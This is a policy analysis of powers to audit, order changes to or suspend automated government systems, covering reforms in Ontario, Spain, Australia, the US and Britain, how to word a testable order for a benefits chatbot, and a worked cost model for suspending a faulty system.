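Ontario's Bill 194 requires provincial institutions to assess privacy risks and report breaches, and gives an existing office, the information and privacy commissioner, more oversight powers, according to Lexpert's *Ontario privacy commissioner highlights FIPPA, MFIPPA reforms in 2025 annual report* (2026). Since July 2025 the commissioner, Patricia Kosseim, has been able to review how an institution handles personal information. If the institution is breaking privacy law, she can order it to stop or change the practice, or to destroy the data, after giving it a chance to be heard. The institution can ask a court to review her order, and wilfully disobeying it is an offence. In 2026 legislators introduced similar reforms for cities, police services and school boards.

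These powers are much the same as a European data protection authority's in scope, so they would not cover the chatbot's false deadline either. Bill 194 also contained a separate law on public bodies' use of AI. Kosseim had asked for independent oversight of that use, but legislators did not give her that role.

The power to issue orders is too new to judge. Kosseim's office opened nearly 2,300 appeals over access to documents in 2025, up 32% in a year, and her staff will have to divide their time between such appeals and reviews of software.

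### Spain's bill to disconnect AI systems

The Spanish government's first draft bill, in March 2025, would have added an emergency power for the responsible authority to provisionally withdraw an AI system from the Spanish market after a serious incident, according to ESMARTCITY (2025). The version that the government sent to parliament in 2026 listed withdrawal, disconnection and prohibition among its corrective measures, according to the consultancy Management Solutions (2026).

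Under the bill, Spain's AI agency, AESIA, would coordinate the work, the central bank would supervise financial systems, and the data protection agency would handle matters involving data, according to La Moncloa's *Council of Ministers* (2026). AESIA is attached to the government's digital ministry, so its position would be awkward if another ministry refused to disconnect a system.

Parliament probably never voted on the plan. The Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026) lists 30 June as the deadline for members to propose amendments, and the legislature ended a few months later. More than 300 pending initiatives lapsed with it, presumably including the AI bill, according to Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026). The AI Act still applies in Spain, but a new parliament would have to start again on the national rules.

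### Proposals for audit and advice

Australia's royal commission into Robodebt made 57 recommendations in 2023. One was for a new or existing body to monitor automated decisions across government, as iTnews reported in *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The body would audit systems for technical quality, fairness, bias and ease of use, but the commission did not propose giving it the power to suspend them. Even so, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2026 that the health department had not complied with this recommendation and one other.

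Plans for a general reform have delayed a safeguard that the law already required. When parliament approved the job-seeker compliance system, it also required the head of the employment department to set up a framework to protect people who dealt with it online. InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* reports that the department paused that work in 2023 so that it would not conflict with government-wide reforms of automated decisions.

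An auditor that tests systems itself would also rely less on what officials say. In March 2026 Australia's anti-corruption commission found that a former deputy secretary of the social services department had intentionally misled the ombudsman during the 2017 investigation of Robodebt, according to Kate Chaney's *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). Chaney, an independent MP, was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decisions. The finding weakens the argument that officials are candid with an overseer who cannot give them orders, though it doesn't show that they would have been more candid if the ombudsman had held binding powers.

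*Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee called in November for immediate changes to let assessors override the aged-care algorithm. This would give the power to the agency's own staff rather than to an independent overseer. An assessor who is present at the assessment can correct a result much sooner than an ombudsman, but someone outside the department would still need to notice if managers discouraged assessors from overriding the algorithm.

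In the United States, Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* proposes an independent authority to oversee the AI that intelligence and military agencies use. It would have access to training data, test results and the models. If a system's risks to people's rights were too great for the need it served, the authority could recommend that the agency stop using it, but the agency could refuse.

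The proposed model is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes. At the end of 2023 the board had 25 staff, only one of them identified as a technologist, and it had published eight reports and four follow-ups since 2007. President Donald Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving it without a quorum. An overseer with only advisory power also depends on publicity, and much of what the proposed authority found would be classified. The proposal would require the authority to seek declassification of its reports, but an agency that wanted to keep a system could often keep the argument about it secret. The Dutch intelligence overseer does not depend on publicity in this way because it can order an operation to stop.

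British calls to regulate public-sector AI do not yet include a plan for enforcement. Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be* (2026) announced a report by Richard Mackenzie-Gray Scott and urged the AI minister to regulate public-sector systems in line with human rights. The announcement named no office that could suspend a system. It did argue for powers over whole systems, on the grounds that a court ruling against one system leaves wider problems with the technology untouched. Victoria Collins, one of three MPs who support the report, added that individual members of the public should not have to identify and challenge harmful systems.

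| Law or proposal | Strongest measure | Grounds | Time to comply | Who can reverse it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding recall | A risk and a breach of the Act, or a risk alone if the system is high-risk | 15 working days at most for a breach | National courts | Fines, if the member state applies them to public bodies |
| Ontario's privacy law | Binding order to stop or change the use of personal information | Breach of privacy rules | Set in the order | Courts | Prosecution for wilful disobedience |
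| Spain's 2026 bill | Binding disconnection or prohibition | Breach of AI rules | Provisional withdrawal in the 2025 draft | Courts | Fines |
| Robodebt commission's body | Audit | Technical faults, bias, unfairness or poor usability | None | No order to reverse | None |
| US national security authority | Recommendation to stop | Risks to rights too great for the need | None | Agency may decline | None |

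### Designs between advice and command

A legislature can choose from several designs that fall between an overseer that can only advise and one that can order anything. Each design addresses a different weakness.

A duty to respond deals with agencies that ignore a recommendation or merely "note" it. The English Court of Appeal created a version of this duty in 2008 in Bradley, the pensions dispute. A minister must have cogent reasons for rejecting an ombudsman's finding, and preferring his own view is not enough, even if that view is reasonable. The following year, the High Court applied this test to a dispute about the insurer Equitable Life and held that the government lacked cogent reasons for rejecting some of the ombudsman's findings.

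Under Bradley, the benefits agency could not dismiss a finding about the care-scoring tool by saying that its engineers disagreed. It might have to produce a test in which half-empty forms ranked as they should. But Bradley covers only findings, not remedies. A statute could also give the agency 30 days to publish either a plan with dates or a refusal with evidence, and could treat silence as acceptance. The agency could still refuse, as British ministers did when they explained in detail why they would not compensate women born in the 1950s and made no payments.

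An agency may also accept a recommendation and then fail to carry it out. Legislators could adapt a remedy from the Omnibus, which lets a company under investigation offer the AI Office commitments that the office can make legally binding. The office can reopen the case if the company breaks them, if the facts change, or if the company supplied misleading information. Under a similar rule for public bodies, an agency might commit to telephoning the families of people with incomplete forms. The agency would have chosen this method itself, so it would have little reason to object that the overseer was making policy. However, some agencies might promise less if they knew that someone could enforce their commitments.

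Another design makes a recommendation binding by default unless ministers openly veto it, as New Zealand does for official information, so an agency cannot avoid complying by delaying. This design would need changes for AI systems, because a faulty tool keeps producing wrong results after the veto. The veto could expire after six months, so that ministers had to renew it and publish how many people the fault had affected by then. But a veto may do ministers little political harm when the people affected are unpopular or cannot vote, as with the asylum seekers in Greece's camps.

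In an emergency, an overseer could have the power to suspend a system for 14 days, after which the suspension would lapse unless a court confirmed it. A judge would be involved much sooner than in the long disputes in Ireland and Austria, and the overseer would have to take evidence to court instead of waiting for the agency to sue. Two weeks is too short to prove a statistical bias, so the judge would have to consider whether the overseer had a serious case and whether suspending the system or leaving it running would do more harm in the meantime. If stopping a system would also stop a service, the overseer should have to show that the agency has a workable substitute.

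Legislators who worry most about unelected power can let overseers issue binding orders only when illegality is proven, and only recommendations in all other cases. Article 79 comes close to this, while Article 82 goes well beyond it. This limit depends on what the law says, and a government can change the law, even for past cases. The Australian Greens (an opposition party with an interest in the charge) say that the government introduced legislation to retrospectively legalise the collection of more than 4 billion Australian dollars in welfare debts (Australian Greens' *Robodebt architects get away scot-free; dodgy welfare compliance and debt recovery continues*).

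A law can also give the power to advise and the power to order changes to different offices. Under the AI Act, bodies that protect fundamental rights, which can include ombudsmen, may obtain documents about a system from the market surveillance authority and ask it to organise technical tests, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* sets out. The Act lets the authority order changes but does not give these bodies that power. An ombudsman could therefore keep an informal relationship with the agency and refer the rare deadlock to the authority. However, officials would soon learn that what they told the ombudsman might reach the authority, so the separation would not fully protect candour.

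### How to write an order that can be tested

Suppose a benefits agency's chatbot tells claimants they have 60 days to appeal when they have only 30, and an overseer with the power to issue reconfiguration orders wants this corrected. An order to "ensure that the chatbot gives accurate information about appeals" would be nearly useless, because the agency could edit the chatbot's instructions, try a few questions and report success, and nobody could tell whether it had complied.

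The order should describe the result and how the overseer will check it, and leave the engineering to the agency.

| Part of the order | Wording for the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Result | Every answer about the time limit gives 30 days or links to the official page on appeals |
| Test | The overseer asks 1,000 questions that the agency has not seen, and the chatbot fails no more than 4 |
| Deadline | 21 days |
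| If it fails | The agency blocks the chatbot from answering questions about deadlines and shows the official page instead |
| Later changes | The agency repeats the test before it uses a new model or new instructions |
| Past cases | The agency searches saved conversations, contacts everyone who got the wrong deadline, and accepts late appeals where the law allows |
| End | The order lapses after 12 months if the chatbot passes two more tests |

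The size of the test matters because a language model can answer correctly many times and then make a mistake. If a chatbot errs on a share *p* of questions, its chance of answering *n* questions without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A chatbot that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 37% chance of answering 100 questions without a mistake, so a 100-question test would often miss the problem.

Requiring a perfect score on a longer test creates the opposite problem. A chatbot that is wrong only 0.2% of the time would fail a 300-question test about 45% of the time. If the test instead has 1,000 questions and allows 4 wrong answers, the chatbot with the 1% error rate passes only about 3% of the time, while the one with the 0.2% error rate passes about 95% of the time.

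These figures hold only if the questions resemble what claimants ask. A thousand versions of "How long do I have to appeal?" would test very little. The overseer should draw on real conversations and include spelling mistakes, other languages, and questions that contain the error, such as "I've got 60 days, haven't I?" A refusal to answer should count as a failure unless the chatbot links to the official page, because otherwise the agency could pass by making the chatbot refuse everything.

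How many errors to accept is partly a policy choice. One reasonable benchmark is the error rate of the agency's telephone staff. If they give the wrong deadline in 2% of calls, it is hard to justify switching off a chatbot that does so in 0.5%. The agency can avoid that choice by sending all questions about deadlines to the official page, which the order permits.

The agency must also keep the conversations until it has found the people who got the wrong answer. The AI Office can already require companies to preserve data it needs for an investigation, and an overseer of public bodies would need the same power from the start of its investigation. Otherwise, even if the agency repaired the chatbot, routine deletion could leave it unable to tell which claimants had missed their deadline because of the wrong answer.

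## A worked comparison of delay and wrongful suspension

An overseer who suspects a fault in an AI system can make two harmful mistakes. It can leave a faulty system running while the agency argues, or it can stop a system that works. A small calculation using only invented numbers helps to compare them.

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to decide 2,000 claims a day (*N*). If the suspected fault is real, the software gets 4% of those decisions harmfully wrong (*e*), and each wrong decision does $1,500 of harm (*h*), for example through rent arrears and expensive loans. Staff can decide the claims by hand at an extra cost of $20 each (*c*), and they make no more mistakes than the software does when it works properly. *P* is the chance that the fault is real, given what the overseer knows so far.

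### When to suspend during a dispute

If the system keeps running, the expected harm each day is *N* × *P* × *e* × *h*. If the overseer suspends it, the agency pays *N* × *c* a day for manual decisions whether or not the fault is real. *N* appears on both sides and cancels out, so suspension is worthwhile when

*P* × *e* × *h* > *c*

A bigger system raises both costs without changing which choice is better. In the example, a real fault harms 80 people a day, at a cost of $120,000, while suspension costs $40,000. The expected cost of the fault equals the cost of suspension when *P* is one third. Overseers should suspend the system if they think a fault is more likely than that, and otherwise let it run while they investigate.

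Judges make a similar choice when someone asks them to stop something before a trial. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, a contract dispute over surgical staplers, appeal judge Posner (1986) expressed the choice as a formula. Under it, a judge should grant the order if *P* times the harm of wrongly refusing it exceeds (1 − *P*) times the harm of wrongly granting it.

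With $60 of harm per decision on one side (4% of $1,500) and $20 on the other, Posner's formula gives a break-even of one quarter instead of one third. The results differ because the agency pays the $20 for a manual decision even when the fault is real, so a justified suspension saves only $40 per decision. With $40 in place of $60, the formula also gives one third.

Posner did not want the formula to become a "quantitative straitjacket", and acknowledged that judges usually cannot put numbers on its factors. He also allowed judges to count harm to people outside the lawsuit, which matters for an automated system because most of the people it harms never complain.

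### Ninety days of negotiation

Suppose the fault is real. If the overseer can only recommend a repair and the agency negotiates for 90 days before the repair is finished, the harm comes to $10.8 million. If the overseer can suspend the system and the agency repairs it in 30 days, the cost is $1.2 million.

The suspension does less harm partly because each day of it is less harmful and partly because it lasts fewer days. An overseer could also get the shorter timetable by ordering the agency to repair the system within 30 days while it keeps running.

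| Response | Cost if the fault is real | Cost if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days of negotiation | $10.8 million | None |
| Order to repair within 30 days, system running | $3.6 million | Some unnecessary engineering |
| 30-day suspension for repair | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |

The repair order achieves three quarters of the saving and does little harm if the overseer is mistaken. American regulators have used something similar for cars. *The Law of Stop* (Perez 2026), a study of legal powers to halt AI and other technologies, describes a 2023 recall of about two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature. The recall was a software update, and every car stayed on the road.

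The table depends on the assumption that an order speeds up the repair. An agency that agrees with a recommendation and fixes the fault in 10 days causes only $1.2 million of harm, the same as the cost of the suspension. A suspension can also last a long time. American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, and lifted the ban in November 2020, after approving new software and other corrections. The grounding was easy to justify because the harm from another crash would have been enormous. But in the benefits example, a 270-day suspension would cost as much as the 90 days of negotiation.

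### Correcting only the people who complain

Suppose the overseer can override individual decisions but cannot change or suspend the system. If one harmed person in ten complains and gets a correct decision at once, that helps 8 of the 80 people harmed each day. The other 72 still suffer $108,000 of harm. Overrides would reduce the harm to the $40,000 that suspension costs only if two thirds of the people harmed complained. Immediate correction is also a generous assumption, since Mr D waited more than two months to get his visa back.

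Overrides are still worth the money. If staff checked 100 complaints a day at $20 each to find the eight justified ones, they would spend $2,000 to prevent $12,000 of harm. The case for override power therefore holds even when suspension would be too expensive. Perez similarly distinguishes reconsidering a loan decision, which is what a person who disputes it wants, from halting a model, which makes sense when the model errs systematically.

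### Changing the inputs

Modest changes to the example can reverse the answer.

| Change to the example | Break-even *P* |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Manual decisions cost an extra $80 | Suspension never pays |
| The fault affects 1% of decisions, not 4% | Suspension never pays |
| Staff deciding by hand make harmful mistakes in an extra 1% of cases | 58% |
| One wronged person in ten already gets an immediate override | 37% |
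| Each wrong decision does $3,000 of harm | 17% |
| The fault affects only refusals, and staff take over just those 500 decisions a day | 8% |

If manual decisions cost an extra $80 each, suspension costs $160,000 a day to prevent at most $120,000 of harm, so it is the wrong choice even if the fault is certain. An order to repair the running system within 30 days would cost $3.6 million, which is cheaper than either suspension or negotiation. An overseer might still be tempted to suspend the system to force a quick repair, because 30 days of suspension would cost $4.8 million, compared with $10.8 million for negotiation.

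The last change in the table matters most in practice. A fault in how software refuses claims does no harm to people whose claims it approves, so there is no reason to stop the approvals. Australia's pause on unlawful benefit cancellations, which the Commonwealth Ombudsman recorded, was similarly narrow. An overseer who can identify the affected decisions can act on much weaker evidence than one who has to stop all of them.

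The model also leaves out the cost of stopping and restarting. Suppose the agency must spend $300,000 recruiting and training staff before it can decide claims by hand. If the fault has an even chance of being real, suspension saves an expected $20,000 a day, so it takes 15 days to recover that cost. A 14-day emergency suspension would fall just short of recovering it unless it led to an earlier repair.

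*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026), by Yan, Roze and colleagues, includes such costs in a more elaborate model of when a supervisor should switch between a cheap autonomous AI agent and more expensive work directed by a person. In their simulations, a method that learned when to switch did better than leaving either the AI or the person in charge throughout. They also analysed records of real AI agents and found that earlier errors helped to predict later ones, whereas the simple model assumes a steady 80 wrong decisions a day. When an agent works on one case over many steps, an early mistake may lead to others. This is less likely with software that decides each claim separately, but a recent run of errors could still be a sign that something has changed.

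### Refusals and appeals

So far the agency has always obeyed orders, but recommendations and orders can both fail. Suppose the fault is real and the overseer recommends a 30-day suspension, which the agency has an even chance of refusing. If the agency agrees, the cost is $1.2 million. If it refuses, the system does harm for 90 days before the agency gives in and repairs it, and the cost is $10.8 million. The average cost of the recommendation is therefore $6 million.

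An order that the agency always obeyed would cost $1.2 million. But if the agency appeals and a court lets the system run during a year-long appeal, the harm reaches $43.8 million. A 10% chance of that outcome raises the average cost of an order to about $5.5 million, close to that of a recommendation. Above about 11%, the order costs more. This comparison favors recommendations because it assumes that an agency that refuses one gives in after 90 days. If the agency would also hold out for a year, the order is better whenever a court is less likely to pause the order than the agency is to refuse a recommendation.

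Neither chance is known for AI systems. The Australian recommendations that Anderson followed up mostly concerned procedures and communication, and there have been too few European appeals over automated systems to estimate a rate.

An agency's freedom to refuse can also be useful, because the agency sometimes knows that the overseer is wrong. Suppose the fault has an even chance of being real, and the agency refuses 90% of mistaken recommendations to suspend but only 10% of sound ones. A recommendation then costs $1.14 million on average, slightly less than the $1.2 million cost of an order that the agency always obeys. If the agency refuses 20% of sound recommendations, the average rises to $1.62 million and the order costs less. In this example, recommendations therefore cost less than orders only if the agency is very good at recognising its own faults and willing to admit them.

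### Harm that the model counts badly or not at all

The inequality gives a dollar of staff time and a dollar of hardship equal weight. Many people would give the hardship more weight, because the agency pays for manual decisions while a wrong refusal harms someone who may have no savings. But claimants can also bear part of *c* if the agency hires too few staff and decisions arrive late. For home care, where the number of places is fixed, the harm of ranking one person too low is only the difference between what that person loses by waiting and what the person who moved up would have lost by waiting.

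Some losses are reversible. In 1976 the U.S. Supreme Court decided in *Mathews v. Eldridge* whether officials had to hold a hearing before ending a person's disability benefits. It considered the person's interest (roughly *h*), the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it (roughly *e*), and the burden on the government (roughly *c*). Anyone who won at a later hearing received all the missed payments, and the majority sided with the government. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that Eldridge's family had lost its home to foreclosure after the payments stopped.

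*h* should therefore include only the harm that a later correction cannot undo. If back payments would make up for $1,000 of the $1,500, *h* falls to $500 and *e* × *h* is $20. Suspension would then break even only if the fault were certain. If some claimants would lose their homes in the meantime, the average harm could be far above $1,500, in which case an overseer should suspend on much weaker evidence.

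Some rights should not be weighed against costs. If a system treats people differently because of their ethnicity, an agency cannot justify keeping it by showing that manual decisions cost more than the harm. The same applies if parliament has required an official to make the decision. The Irish data protection authority's order about facial templates rested on the lack of a lawful basis, so an estimate of *h* could not have settled whether the order was right. The inequality is most useful when the law allows the system and the dispute is about how often it goes wrong.

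Suspension also affects what an agency learns. The agency may test its next system more carefully, and staff who decide claims by hand may notice a mistake in the rules that the software had applied for years. But a suspended system produces no new results, so it may be harder to learn whether a less serious version of the fault ever existed.

Overseers make mistakes too. Suppose an overseer puts *P* at one half whenever a certain kind of evidence turns up, but the suspected fault proves real only one time in five. Each suspension then costs the agency $40,000 a day and prevents an average of $24,000 a day in harm, for an average net loss of $480,000 over 30 days. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) describes regulation itself as both reducing risks and creating new harms.

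Suspending too much can do harm that outlasts the order. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US government banned deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the ban because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed, but the government then issued another ban with the same effect. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, permits fell sharply and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The oil spill presumably caused some of these losses. A benefits agency that dismissed its engineers during a suspension could have similar trouble restarting.

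### What an overseer could measure before acting

*N* is the easiest input to find. Agencies log their decisions, and some publish the totals. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Single Assessment System (SAS) quarterly needs assessment data report* (2026) gives the number of Australian aged-care assessments and how long they took. But the figures for the last quarter of 2025 came out at the end of May 2026, so an overseer who needs current numbers would have to ask for the logs.

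The overseer could estimate *c* by timing staff as they decide a few dozen claims by hand. An agency opposed to suspension has a reason to overstate *c*, so the overseer should choose the claims and watch the staff decide them. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service when an AI system stops. A similar duty would require benefits agencies to have a manual procedure ready in advance, which would lower *c* and make it easier to check.

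Measuring *e* takes more work but can be cheap. Experienced staff could decide 1,000 past claims again without seeing the software's decisions. At $20 each, this would cost $20,000, as much as half a day of suspension. If they found 40 harmful errors of the suspected kind, the true rate would probably be between about 3% and 5.5%. Even at 3%, the harm would be $45 per decision, well above *c*. A sample of 100 would detect a fault of this size about 98% of the time, but it would be too small to justify a decision about suspension. If it contained four errors, the true rate could be as low as 1%, and suspension would then cost more than the harm it prevented. Anderson's aged-care investigation produced no such estimate, according to EconoTimes.

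The same test improves the estimate of *P*, because it either demonstrates the suspected fault or shows that it is unlikely. If the overseer suspends the system during a week-long test and lifts the suspension as soon as the test finds no fault, a mistaken suspension costs $280,000 instead of $1.2 million.

*h* is the hardest to measure. An overseer can interview people who received wrong decisions and add up their late fees, debts and lost wages, but has to make a value judgement about a month of fear or a missed medical appointment. In the example, once the fault is certain, the overseer only needs to know whether the average irreparable harm is more than $500, because above that amount suspension is the better choice. A few dozen interviews may be enough to find out.
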